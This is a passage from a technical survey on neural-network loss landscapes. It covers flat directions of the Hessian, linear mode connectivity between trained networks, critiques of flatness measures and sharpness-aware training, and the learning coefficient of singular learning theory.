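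Collecting more data from the same source does not remove directions that are flat for the expected loss. Moving along them may leave the function unchanged on every input, or only on the inputs the source produces, as in model B when x₁ always equals x₂.

Counting flat directions in a real network also requires deciding what counts as flat. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) studies recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Each network has 4,611 parameters, few enough to compute every eigenvalue of the Hessian. The participation ratio of these eigenvalues, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², averages 23.2 over five trained networks. This ratio would equal k if k eigenvalues were equal and the rest were zero, so about 23 directions carry most of the curvature. But the other eigenvalues fall off smoothly over nine orders of magnitude,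 with no gap between sharp and flat directions.

The Hessian of a large language model is too large to write down in full. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) estimates the distribution of its eigenvalues by multiplying it by chosen vectors, which only requires comparing gradients at two nearby parameter settings. In Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters, Granziol and Juarev found isolated outliers, and using 30 times as much data barely changed the result. The outliers disappeared from the estimate when the two settings were too close together or too far apart. An OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters had very large negative eigenvalues on Wikipedia text, so it was not at a minimum of the loss on that text. Granziol and Juarev call this result only indicative because they do not know what data the model was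 trained on.

Such estimates cannot distinguish an exact zero from a small number. Cooper's theorem does not help, because large language models usually train on far more words than they have parameters, and their loss cannot reach zero when the same words have several possible continuations. The outliers appear in both small networks and language models, but the number of exactly flat directions in a language model is unknown.

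### Paths between separately trained networks

Eigenvalues describe the loss only near a single solution. Training runs from different random starts end far apart, but in 2018 Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues independently found that curved paths with almost no rise in loss usually connect their endpoints. Şimşek and colleagues later proved that adding one extra unit per layer can connect separate solutions, but their full description of the solution set assumes infinitely many examples covering the whole input space. With finite data, there can be additional solutions that compute different functions.

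A straight path is a stricter test. Move from θ_A to θ_B in a straight line and compare the loss on the way with the weighted average of the losses at the ends. The largest excess is the barrier:

max over 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 of L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − (1 − t)L(θ_A) − tL(θ_B).

Two networks are linearly connected if the loss barely rises along the straight line between their weights. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), separately trained networks usually are not linearly connected unless one first accounts for their parameter symmetries.

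Symmetries can create a loss barrier on the straight line between two networks that compute the same function. In Model A, the points (2, ½) and (½, 2) are two such networks, but at their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), ab = 1.5625 and the loss is about 0.32. Rescaling one network to match the other removes the barrier. The same problem arises when two networks have their units in different orders, because averaging their weights mixes units with unrelated roles.

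Entezari and colleagues therefore conjectured in 2021 that solutions found by SGD are linearly connected once one has put their units in matching order. Testing this requires a good match, and a layer of 512 units has 512! possible orders. There are three common methods:

- Activation matching runs both networks on the same data and pairs units that respond alike.
- Weight matching needs no data and pairs units with similar incoming and outgoing weights. Finding the best match for all layers at once is computationally intractable, so the usual algorithm improves one layer at a time.
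- Learned matching uses gradient descent to adjust the match until the loss between the two networks is low.

Matching by reordering alone worked for simple networks and, under certain conditions, for convolutional ones, but transformers also needed rotations. Each transformer layer adds its result to a running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer normalises that vector before reading it. Once the normalisation's learned scale factors are absorbed into neighbouring matrices, one can rotate the whole stream and compensate in the matrices that read from it and write to it, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. For vectors of length 256, these rotations form a family of 32,640 dimensions.

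In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) included these rotations in the match. They trained small vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and two small language models built like GPT-2. The table gives the barriers on test data.

| Matching method | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
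| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned, residual stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching started from the result of weight matching. It left the order of units and heads essentially unchanged and made only small corrections to the rotation. But those corrections removed the barrier in the vision models.

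In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) applied the idea to published models and let both networks move towards each other. For pairs of Pythia-160M models, the barrier was 6.28 without matching, 6.04 with weight matching, 0.39 with Theus and colleagues' method, and 0.18 with their own. For Pythia-1B, it fell from 4.60 to 0.23. A rise of 0.23 in the loss raises the model's perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by about 26 per cent, so a small barrier remains. The barrier stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters but was clearly higher for OLMo-7B, another open language model.

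The OLMo result does not refute the conjecture, because every measured barrier depends on how well the two networks are matched. For Pythia-160M, Li and Shen's method left a barrier of 0.18, but this rose to 0.37 when the method could not change the axes inside the attention heads. The barrier was 0.27 when the method could transform only one of the two networks, although they prove that any match found by transforming both can also be achieved by transforming one. Transforming both therefore helped by making the search easier, and a better search might lower the barrier for OLMo too. The successful matches are stronger evidence than the OLMo result, although they support a broader conjecture than the original, one that allows rotations as well as reorderings.

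Bürgin and colleagues tested the role of symmetry by removing it. They fixed some weights in each layer so that no reordering of the units preserved the function. When the fixed weights were zero, separately trained networks still had high barriers between them, and matching lowered these about as much as in ordinary networks. Units could still exchange roles on the data because a pixel's value can often be predicted from other pixels, which makes up for a missing connection. Large fixed weights gave the units stable roles and made matching largely unnecessary, provided the data varied in enough directions. Training accuracy halfway between two networks was 46.4 percentage points lower than at the ends when the data had intrinsic dimension 2, but only 6.1 points lower when it had dimension 32.

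### Connected networks can compute different functions

Theus and colleagues suggest that solutions far apart in parameter space may compute similar functions, and that symmetries make them look more different than they are. A low barrier between two solutions does not establish this, because it measures only the loss. The transformations used in matching preserve each network's function exactly, so two classifiers that disagree about an image before matching still disagree about it afterwards.

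Bürgin and colleagues prove that the loss barrier between two networks is small if each network on the straight path between them outputs roughly the weighted average of their outputs. This holds for squared error and cross-entropy because both are convex in the network's outputs, so the loss of an average of two outputs is never higher than the average of their losses. Two networks can therefore be linearly connected even if they compute different functions and disagree on the training data.

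In model B the averaging is exact. The loss is zero everywhere on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), but the output on the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 falls from 1 to 0 along that line.

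## Flatness and the trouble with measuring it

The oldest proposal for distinguishing solutions with equal loss is to compare the shape of the loss around them. A solution is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Many researchers have argued that flat solutions generalise better, but whether they are right depends on how one measures flatness.

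### The common measures

The simplest measure of flatness at a minimum θ is λ_max, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian H. Another is the trace of H, the sum of all its eigenvalues. Adding independent noise of variance ρ² to every parameter raises the loss by about ½ρ² tr H on average.

Worst-case sharpness uses a region of finite size:

S(θ) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ) − L(θ).

One measure of sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a ball of radius ρ around a minimum θ. For small ρ this is about ½ρ²λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at θ. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) replaces the ball with a box in which each parameter θᵢ can change by up to ε(|θᵢ| + 1), then divides the largest rise in loss by 1 + L(θ) and multiplies by 100. An older measure is the volume of the connected region around θ in which the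 loss stays within a chosen tolerance of its minimum.

On the hyperbola ab = 1 in model A, the Hessian has rows (2b², 2) and (2, 2a²). Its eigenvalues are 0 and 2(a² + b²), so λ_max and the trace are equal. Both vary along the hyperbola, as does the worst-case rise, although every point on it gives the same function. In model B, the solutions give different functions, but the nonzero eigenvalue is always 4 and the worst-case rise is always exactly 2ρ², so none of the three measures distinguishes between them.

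### The description-length argument

The classic case for flatness comes from Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*. It has four premises:

1. A network together with a list of its remaining errors is a description of the training targets, for someone who already knows the inputs.
2. The description needs to give each weight only precisely enough to keep the outputs nearly unchanged. If a weight can move by Δ in either direction, it takes about log₂(1/Δ) bits, plus a constant.
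3. The total for all the weights is therefore minus the logarithm of the volume of a box around the solution, plus a constant. Among networks with equally small training error, the one with the largest box has the shortest description.
4. Networks with shorter descriptions generalise better. This is the minimum description length principle.

To encode a weight between −1 and 1, one can repeatedly halve the interval and record each time which half contains the weight. Reaching a tolerance of 1/8 takes at most four halvings, and reaching 1/1024 takes at most eleven.

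Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed a training method to find large boxes. One test had 200 examples with noisy labels, on which no method could get below 9.27 per cent error. Ten ordinary networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and ten trained for flatness ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it. The flat networks effectively used only one of their 20 hidden units.

The third premise is weaker than it looks, because the size of the box can depend on how the network represents the function. This does no harm in model A, where b needs about 3.3 more bits at (10, 0.1) than at (1, 1), but a needs 3.3 fewer. It does matter for a ReLU unit with three incoming weights and one outgoing weight. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing one leaves the function unchanged, but it doubles the tolerance of each incoming weight and halves that of the outgoing one. The box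 becomes four times as large, which saves two bits even though the function is no simpler. The range of permitted weights limits how far this rescaling can go.

The fourth premise needs support too. A short description is a reason to expect good generalisation only if the code gives short descriptions to the kinds of functions that occur in practice. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber meet this condition through their choice of prior over functions, with which they postulate that the most probable network is flat.

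### One function at many sharpnesses

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks to criticize the usual measures of flatness in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. Their argument also applies to model A, where the nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), although both points give the same function.

Worst-case sharpness has the same problem. Moving a distance of 0.1 from (1, 1) raises the loss by at most about 0.02. Moving the same distance from (10, 0.1) can reach (10, 0), where the network outputs zero for every input and the loss is 1. The box used by Keskar and colleagues narrows this gap because it lets larger weights change more, but with ε = 0.001 the largest rise in loss at (10, 0.1) is still about nine times that at (1, 1).

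Measuring flatness by volume fails in the opposite way. The region where the loss of model A is below 0.01 is a strip of width 0.2/a along the hyperbola. Its area between a = 1 and a = A is 0.2 ln A, which grows without limit as A increases. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is also infinite for every minimum of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, provided neither weight matrix is zero, so all such minima are infinitely flat by this measure.

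They add a more general objection, which is that the choice of parameters is arbitrary. In model B, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally sharp. Write a as α³ and train α instead. The model can still compute exactly the same functions, but the nonzero eigenvalue is now 2(9α⁴ + 1), which is 20 at the first solution and 2 at the second. (The learning coefficient does not change under a smooth change of parameters with a smooth inverse, which is one reason to prefer it.)

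The objection proves that sharp solutions can generalise, but not that training finds the artificially sharp ones. Flatness could still correlate with good generalisation among the networks that training produces. The objection also works in only one direction, because rescaling can raise the eigenvalue in model A without limit but can't lower it below 4.

### Measures that correct for rescaling

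The usual response is to measure each parameter change relative to the size of the parameter. Kwon and colleagues did this in 2021 with adaptive sharpness, which limits the length of the vector with entries δᵢ/|θᵢ| instead of the length of δ. On the hyperbola in model A, changing a by a fraction u and b by a fraction v changes ab by about u + v from any starting point. The worst-case rise in loss is therefore about 2ρ² everywhere on the curve, including (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) shows that adaptive sharpness is unchanged by any rescaling of individual parameters that preserves the function.

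Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues introduced in 2021, applies to a single layer. If w_s is the row of weights leading to output s, and H_{s,s′} is the block of second derivatives for rows s and s′, then

κ = Σ_{s,s′} (w_s · w_s′) tr H_{s,s′}.

A high κ means a sharp solution, despite the name. If we take a as the layer in model A, then κ = a² × 2b² = 2 at every solution.

These corrections handle the example of Dinh and colleagues, but they don't account for every parameter symmetry. In the attention head with 8,192 flat dimensions, only 128 rescale individual axes. The others mix axes, which generally changes adaptive sharpness even though the function stays the same.

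In classifiers, measured sharpness also depends on the scale of the network's outputs. Once a network labels every training example correctly, enlarging its output weights makes it more confident without changing its predicted labels. As the weights grow, the cross-entropy and the adaptive sharpness both fall towards zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measure sharpness after dividing the network's output scores by their standard deviation.

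Even a measure that depends only on the function may be the wrong one. Andriushchenko and colleagues study a linear model with coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ, which amounts to many copies of model A side by side. On idealised data, and with a suitable correction for rescaling, average-case sharpness is Σ|βᵢ| and worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. The coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have average-case sharpness 1 and worst-case sharpness 1, while (½, ½, ½, ½) have 2 and ½, so the two measures rank the solutions in opposite orders. The average-case measure is the better guide if the true rule uses few inputs, and the worst-case measure is better if it uses many.

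Model B shows the same dependence on the data. Its adaptive sharpness is ρ²(a² + b²), so the flattest solution is (½, ½). If the target depends on x₁ alone, the correct solution is (1, 0), which is twice as sharp.

### Sharpness and test accuracy

Keskar and colleagues gave the idea its modern prominence. Practitioners already knew that training on large batches often produced worse networks. Keskar and colleagues trained each of six networks five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches of a tenth of the training set. The table gives mean test accuracy in per cent and mean sharpness for their box with ε = 0.001.

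| Network and data | Accuracy: small batch | Accuracy: large batch | Sharpness: small batch | Sharpness: large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (digits) | 98.03 | 97.81 | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02 | 59.45 | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04 | 77.26 | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24 | 87.26 | 8.68 | 925.32 |
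| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58 | 46.45 | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08 | 57.81 | 12.83 | 421.84 |

In every row, the large batch gave a sharper and less accurate network, but the size of one effect doesn't predict the size of the other. On MNIST, sharpness rose 167-fold and accuracy fell by 0.22 points. In the shallow CIFAR-100 network, sharpness rose only ninefold, but accuracy fell by 3.13 points.

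Batch size could also affect sharpness and accuracy separately. Large-batch training takes fewer steps for the same amount of data. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) cites an observation by Keskar and colleagues that small-batch runs end farther from their starting point. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes experiments in which the accuracy gap disappeared once large-batch training made enough weight updates.

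In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tried to deal with such common causes on a large scale. They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying seven settings, including batch size, learning rate, depth and width. All runs stopped at the same training loss. For each of 40 measures, they calculated how often the network with the higher value also had the larger generalisation gap. To limit spurious agreement, they also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over the seven settings. Depth alone, used as a measure, would score 0.362 on the plain rank correlation but only 0.11 on the averaged one.

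Measures based on sharpness predicted generalization best overall, while many based on the size of the weights predicted that it would change in the opposite direction from what was observed. Good average results can hide complete failures under particular conditions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) re-examined 24 measures derived from this collection and found that each one always predicted the wrong direction under at least one set of conditions.

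Andriushchenko and colleagues then tested adaptive sharpness on more recent networks. Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8 to 37.2 per cent, adaptive sharpness didn't separate the models with low error from those with high error. Without the correction for the scale of the scores, the flattest models tended to have the highest error.

They also examined 72 versions of CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, nearly all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet. Sharpness did not predict which versions did best on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the sharper versions consistently did better on drawings, sketches and deliberately difficult photographs. The learning rate could plausibly explain this, because a high rate tends to produce flatter solutions but also changes more of what CLIP learned from its much larger original dataset.

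Their experiment with BERT, a pretrained language model, is the most relevant to how training selects among solutions that fit equally well. They took 50 copies that other researchers had fine-tuned on the same data to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seeds and did almost equally well on held-out examples. But on HANS, a test that catches models relying on shortcuts such as shared words, their accuracy on one type of question ranged from 5 to 55 per cent. Sharpness was nearly useless for telling these copies apart, with correlations that never exceeded 0.04.

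Experiments on small networks didn't support the hypothesis overall either. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1 per cent training error. Among residual networks trained with the same data augmentation, flatter ones did generalise better, but across all the residual networks the correlation was 0.30 with the correction for scale and −0.36 without it. A measure can work within one family of training runs and fail across families, which may explain why earlier studies seemed to favour the hypothesis more.

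### Training for flatness

Correlations would matter less if making a network flatter reliably made it better. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021, appears to offer such a test. Instead of L(θ), it aims to minimise

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ).

Each step approximates the maximum by moving a distance ρ uphill along the gradient. The method then computes the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original parameters. Each step therefore requires roughly two gradient computations instead of one.

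At the solutions of model A, the SAM objective is about ρ²(a² + b²), which is lowest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Minimising it moves the parameters along the hyperbola without changing the function. In model B the objective is 2ρ² at every solution, so it does not favour any function over another. In larger networks SAM can change the function, and it often improves accuracy on images. To attribute the improvement to flatness, one would have to show that the solutions became flatter and that SAM did not help in some other way.

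Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that the solutions often became sharper. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 with ten random seeds, using the same initial weights and data order for every method. Corrupted test images have added noise, compression or other damage, and augmentation means randomly rotating and cropping the training images.

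| Training method | Test accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corrupted images (%) | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0 | 58.6 | 34.6 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 66.3 | 75.1 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| Augmentation | 88.6 | 68.8 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 71.4 | 4,971 |

The best network had a κ more than 140 times that of the baseline. Weight decay raised κ without improving accuracy, so sharpness is not an advantage in itself. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of images, SAM alone raised accuracy from 50.3 to 53.7 per cent while slightly lowering another rescaling-invariant measure of sharpness. SAM can therefore improve accuracy whether these measures rise or fall. Its success is poor evidence that flatness helps in general, though flatness in the particular directions that SAM tests could still help.

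Mason-Williams and colleagues propose that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function. They trained small networks to separate two rings of points and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but the solutions became sharper as the gap narrowed. Random labels produced much sharper solutions still. Each gap is a different task, so the experiment does not show how sharpness relates to the choice among solutions to one task.

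Confidence may account for part of the rise in the CIFAR-10 table. A network can look flat simply because it assigns very high probability to the correct labels on the training data. For a classifier with two categories, the curvature of the cross-entropy contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct label. This factor is about 0.09 at p = 0.9 and about 0.001 at p = 0.999. The baseline networks fitted the training set perfectly, whereas those trained with augmentation and SAM reached about 97.7 per cent accuracy on it.

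### Is flatness necessary?

If encouraging flatness gives an unclear answer, another approach is to prevent it. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, began with small transformers learning modular arithmetic. These networks show grokking, meaning that they start to perform well on new examples long after they fit the training set perfectly. κ stayed high while the networks had only memorised their examples and fell sharply when they began to generalise.

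Han and colleagues then changed the training loss to reward a high κ. With this reward in place throughout training, a residual network on CIFAR-10 reached about 60 per cent validation accuracy, compared with about 78 per cent at best. In another run, they removed the reward after 200 epochs (passes through the data) and added standard regularisation. Accuracy recovered, and κ fell from 2,210 to 1.91. For a vision transformer on 100 ImageNet categories, the corresponding accuracies were about 38 and 43 per cent.

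These results show that this way of forcing κ up harms generalisation. They don't show that a low κ is strictly necessary, since 60 per cent accuracy is far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The reward may also harm generalisation in ways other than raising κ. Han and colleagues note that it conflicts with cross-entropy, because the reward works only when the network is uncertain and cross-entropy pushes the network towards confident answers. They also report that encouraging flatness brings little improvement, and suggest that SGD may already favour flat solutions.

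They prove that κ is low under neural collapse, a state in which the last hidden layer gives nearly the same activations to all images of a category. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) objects that this result leaves the link to generalisation unproven.

Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a more basic problem. Han and colleagues did not use κ itself as the reward but an upper bound that is easier to compute. For one example, with last-layer weights W, hidden activations h and output probabilities p, the bound is

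‖W‖² ‖h‖² (1 − ‖p‖²).

Adding the same vector to every row of W raises all the scores for an image by the same amount. Scores of 2 and 0 might become 7 and 5, which give the same probabilities. The function and κ stay the same, but the bound can increase without limit. Training can therefore obtain part of the reward without making the solution any sharper.

Opazo took 45 trained networks and made a copy of each that computed the same function but had a bound 100 times higher. After one training step with the reward, the original and the copy computed different functions in all 45 pairs. Subtracting the average row from W before computing the bound removed the discrepancy. The factor of 100 is artificial, since in ordinary residual networks the average row inflated the bound by only 10 to 12 per cent at the start. In longer CIFAR-10 runs, the original reward again reduced test accuracy, by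 10.6 points on average, and accuracy recovered when the reward was removed. But the runs did not consistently show memorisation followed by generalisation, and Opazo concludes that they do not settle whether flatness is necessary.

### The flattest solutions

Rescaling can't flatten a solution indefinitely, so the sharpness of the flattest solution for each function may still be informative. Suppose model A has to learn f(x) = kx, so that its solutions satisfy ab = k. The Hessian trace at these solutions, 2(a² + b²), has no upper limit, but its minimum is 4|k|, which depends only on the function.

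In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) apply this idea to two-layer networks with ReLU and similar activations. The inputs are d-dimensional Gaussian vectors, and the target depends on only a few directions in the input space. For a ReLU network with unit-length incoming weight vectors and outgoing weights aⱼ, they show that the trace of the flattest rescaled copy is √d Σ|aⱼ|, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

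Some solutions fit n training examples but have incoming weights that point away from the directions that matter. For ReLU networks, the trace of such a solution is at least about √n times the lowest possible value, however it is rescaled. These bad solutions therefore can't be among the flattest, although good solutions can be arbitrarily sharp.

A second theorem covers targets that are sums of functions that each depend on a single direction. For these targets, every solution whose trace is within a constant factor of the minimum generalises, with an error that shrinks as n grows. The theorem requires that a network of the same kind can approximate the target very closely and that the labels have almost no noise. With 5,000 hidden units and 500 examples, the noise must be of order 0.0006 or smaller, compared with a signal of order 1. In the paper's experiments at this size, the flattest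 solutions generalised in most cases, but not when a ReLU network learned a function of a single direction.

The assumption of Gaussian inputs also matters. Vardhan and colleagues cite a 2023 counterexample by Wen and colleagues in which all inputs are lists of 1s and −1s, and some of the flattest solutions fail on new examples. The theorems also do not establish whether training reaches the flattest solutions.

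## The learning coefficient: measuring degeneracy where curvature fails

Sharpness measures based on curvature give the same value at the centre of the cross where a²b² = 0 as on a flat region, although the loss rises along the diagonals. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe founded around 2000, handles such points by measuring volume. Its central quantity, the learning coefficient, is the rate at which the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the permitted excess loss goes to zero.

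### Why the usual complexity penalty fails

The theory treats a network as a statistical model that assigns a probability to every possible output. The loss is the average negative log probability of the data. Cross-entropy has this form, and so does squared error, up to a scale and a constant, if the noise is Gaussian. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) call a model regular if different parameters always give different probabilities and the Fisher information matrix has only positive eigenvalues everywhere, and singular otherwise.

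Statisticians often compare regular models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is n times the loss plus a penalty of (d/2) log n, for d parameters and n examples. The data fix each parameter to within about 1/√n, and that precision adds ½ log n per parameter to the penalty.

BIC penalizes a parameter even when the data leave it free, though such a parameter should add no penalty. For the CIFAR-10 network with three hidden layers and 50,000 training images, the penalty is about 9.4 million. A model with no parameters that gives every category a probability of one tenth has no penalty and a total loss of 50,000 × log 10, or about 115,000. BIC would therefore rank this model above the network even if the network fit every training image perfectly.

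More data would not make BIC valid for this network, even though BIC is a large-sample formula and the network has far more parameters than examples. The derivation of BIC includes the term ½ log det H, and det H is zero if even one direction is flat. *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics for Unknown Information Source* (2022) notes that BIC does not approximate the true Bayesian score of singular models with surplus parameters.

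### The volume law

Take a bounded set of parameters, and let V(ε) be the volume of the part where the expected loss is within ε of its minimum. Watanabe showed that as ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, the whole number m is its multiplicity, and c is a constant. A smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so the minimum is more degenerate.

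For the quadratic bowl L = θ₁² + … + θ_d², the region is a ball of radius √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. Making the bowl steeper or shallower changes c but not λ.

In model A, the loss is below ε in a strip of width 2√ε/a along the hyperbola, and the area of this strip between a = 1 and a = 2 is 2√ε log 2. Here λ = ½ and m = 1, because only one of the two directions raises the loss. The length of the strip affects only the constant c. Dinh and colleagues could make the volume around a minimum infinite because their strip was infinitely long, but here the volume is finite because the set is bounded.

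For the cross, a²b² is below ε if |ab| < √ε. In the quadrant where a and b run from 0 to 1, that region has area

√ε + ∫ (√ε/a) da = √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)),

with the integral running from √ε to 1. The other three quadrants are the same. As ε shrinks, the logarithm dominates, so λ = ½ and m = 2. On either arm, away from the centre, λ is also ½ but m is 1. Counting zero eigenvalues at the centre would suggest two free directions and a λ of zero. In fact the crossing leaves λ unchanged and only raises m.

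When the loss is a sum of powers of separate parameters, λ is the sum of their contributions: ½ for θ², ¼ for θ⁴ and 0 for an unused parameter. Products of powers follow a different rule. The Hessian at the origin is zero for both a⁴ + b⁴ and a²b⁴, but λ there is ½ for the first and ¼ for the second.

The general method uses a theorem that Hironaka proved in 1964. With suitable new coordinates u, any analytic loss becomes, up to a positive factor, a product of even powers u₁^(2k₁)…u_d^(2k_d) near its minima, and the volume element is multiplied by |u₁^(h₁)…u_d^(h_d)|. Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), and m is the largest number of coordinates that share this value at one point. Finding suitable coordinates is the hard part for a real network, but for the bowl a² + b² the substitution a = u, b = uv works. It turns the loss into u²(1 + v²) and multiplies the area element by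 |u|, so λ = (1 + 1)/2 = 1, which is d/2 as expected.

Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth change of parameters with a smooth inverse. Such a change multiplies small volumes by a bounded factor, which affects only c. The points (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in model A therefore have the same λ, although their curvatures differ fiftyfold. The coefficient also fixes a problem in Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's description-length argument. When m = 1, halving an already small permitted error adds about λ bits to the description, however the weights are rescaled.

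### Free energy and the switch between solutions

The Bayesian posterior gives each parameter setting θ a weight proportional to φ(θ) exp(−nLₙ(θ)), where φ is the prior and Lₙ is the average loss over the n training samples. The free energy F of a region is minus the logarithm of the total weight inside it, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability.

Parameters whose loss is much more than 1/n above the minimum contribute almost nothing. The total weight is therefore roughly exp(−nLₙ(θ*)) times V(1/n), where θ* is an optimal setting. Inserting the volume law gives Watanabe's expansion:

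Fₙ = nLₙ(θ*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term.

For a regular model, this reduces to BIC. The prior affects only the last term, as long as it is positive at θ*.

A law for generalisation follows the same pattern. Let G be the expected loss of the prediction averaged over the posterior, minus the lowest expected loss the model can reach. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) treats free energy and generalisation loss as two measures of how well a model and prior suit the data. They are connected because adding one example raises the average free energy by the expected loss of predicting that example. The term λ log n grows by about λ/n, which suggests

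E[G] ≈ λ/n.

With λ = 500 and 50,000 examples, the excess loss would be 0.01. If λ were d/2 for the CIFAR-10 network, the excess loss would be about 17 per image, more than seven times the loss of blind guessing.

Both results assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution, that the parameter set is bounded and that the log probabilities are analytic in the parameters. ReLU networks do not satisfy the last assumption in general. Both results also need a condition called relatively finite variance, which requires, among other things, that all optimal parameters make the same predictions on the data distribution. This condition holds if some parameter setting reproduces the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data. The generalisation law also concerns an average over the posterior, whereas ordinary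 training returns a single network.

The expansion shows how the posterior trades accuracy against degeneracy. Suppose one solution has loss 0.5 and λ = 10, while another has loss 0.4 and λ = 30. If we ignore the smaller terms, their free energies are as follows.

| Examples | First solution: 0.5n + 10 log n | Second solution: 0.4n + 30 log n |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 312.1 | 386.4 |
| 1,457 | 801.3 | 801.3 |
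| 3,000 | 1,580.1 | 1,440.2 |

With 500 examples, nearly all the posterior lies around the less accurate solution. The two solutions have equal posterior weight at about 1,457 examples. The switch is abrupt: with about 58 fewer examples, the odds are 150 to 1 for the less accurate solution, and with about 58 more, they are 150 to 1 for the more accurate one. The bounded terms and chance differences between samples can move the switching point.

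If the two solutions have equal loss, there is no switch, and the odds in favour of the smaller coefficient are roughly n raised to the difference in λ. With 50,000 examples, a difference of 1 gives odds of about 50,000 to 1. *Patterning* (2026) calls this internal model selection, which is Watanabe's term. Internal model selection can separate solutions that fit equally well only if their coefficients differ. In model B, λ is ½ at every point of the solution line, so the choice between (1, 0) and (½, ½) depends on the prior.

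### Networks with known coefficients

Exact learning coefficients are known for only a few families of networks. The most realistic of these are deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices in a row with no nonlinearity. Aoyagi published a formula for them in 2024, which Lau and colleagues restate.

Suppose every layer has width 100 and the target is a matrix of rank 10. Aoyagi's formula gives λ = 5,000 for a network of one matrix, 3,987.5 for two and 3,177.5 for ten, while d/2, half the parameter count, rises from 5,000 to 10,000 to 50,000. All three networks can compute the same functions. λ falls because extra depth adds parameters but adds even more ways to change them without changing the product.

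*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on the local learning coefficient for networks with one nonlinear hidden layer, at a class of singular points with redundant units. Kurumadani explains the bound as a shopping problem. The items are terms in the Taylor series of the activation function, and a term of degree s costs s. The budget is the number of incoming weights on redundant units, and the number of outgoing weights limits how many items one may buy. One buys the cheapest items first and may buy a fraction of an item. Each item adds ½ to the bound.

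Suppose a network has H tanh units, one input, one output, no biases and a target of zero, so that all H units are redundant. The series for tanh contains only the odd powers 1, 3, 5 and so on. If the first n of these powers add up to exactly H, then λ = n/2. One unit gives λ = ½, as for the cross. Four units give λ = 1, because 1 + 3 = 4, and a hundred units give λ = 5, because the first ten odd numbers add up to 100. A hundred units have 200 parameters, and a regular model with that many would have λ = 100.

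The bound agrees with exact values from earlier work when the network has one input, but the true coefficient can be lower when it has two or more. The result assumes that a network of the same kind, possibly with fewer units, generated the data.

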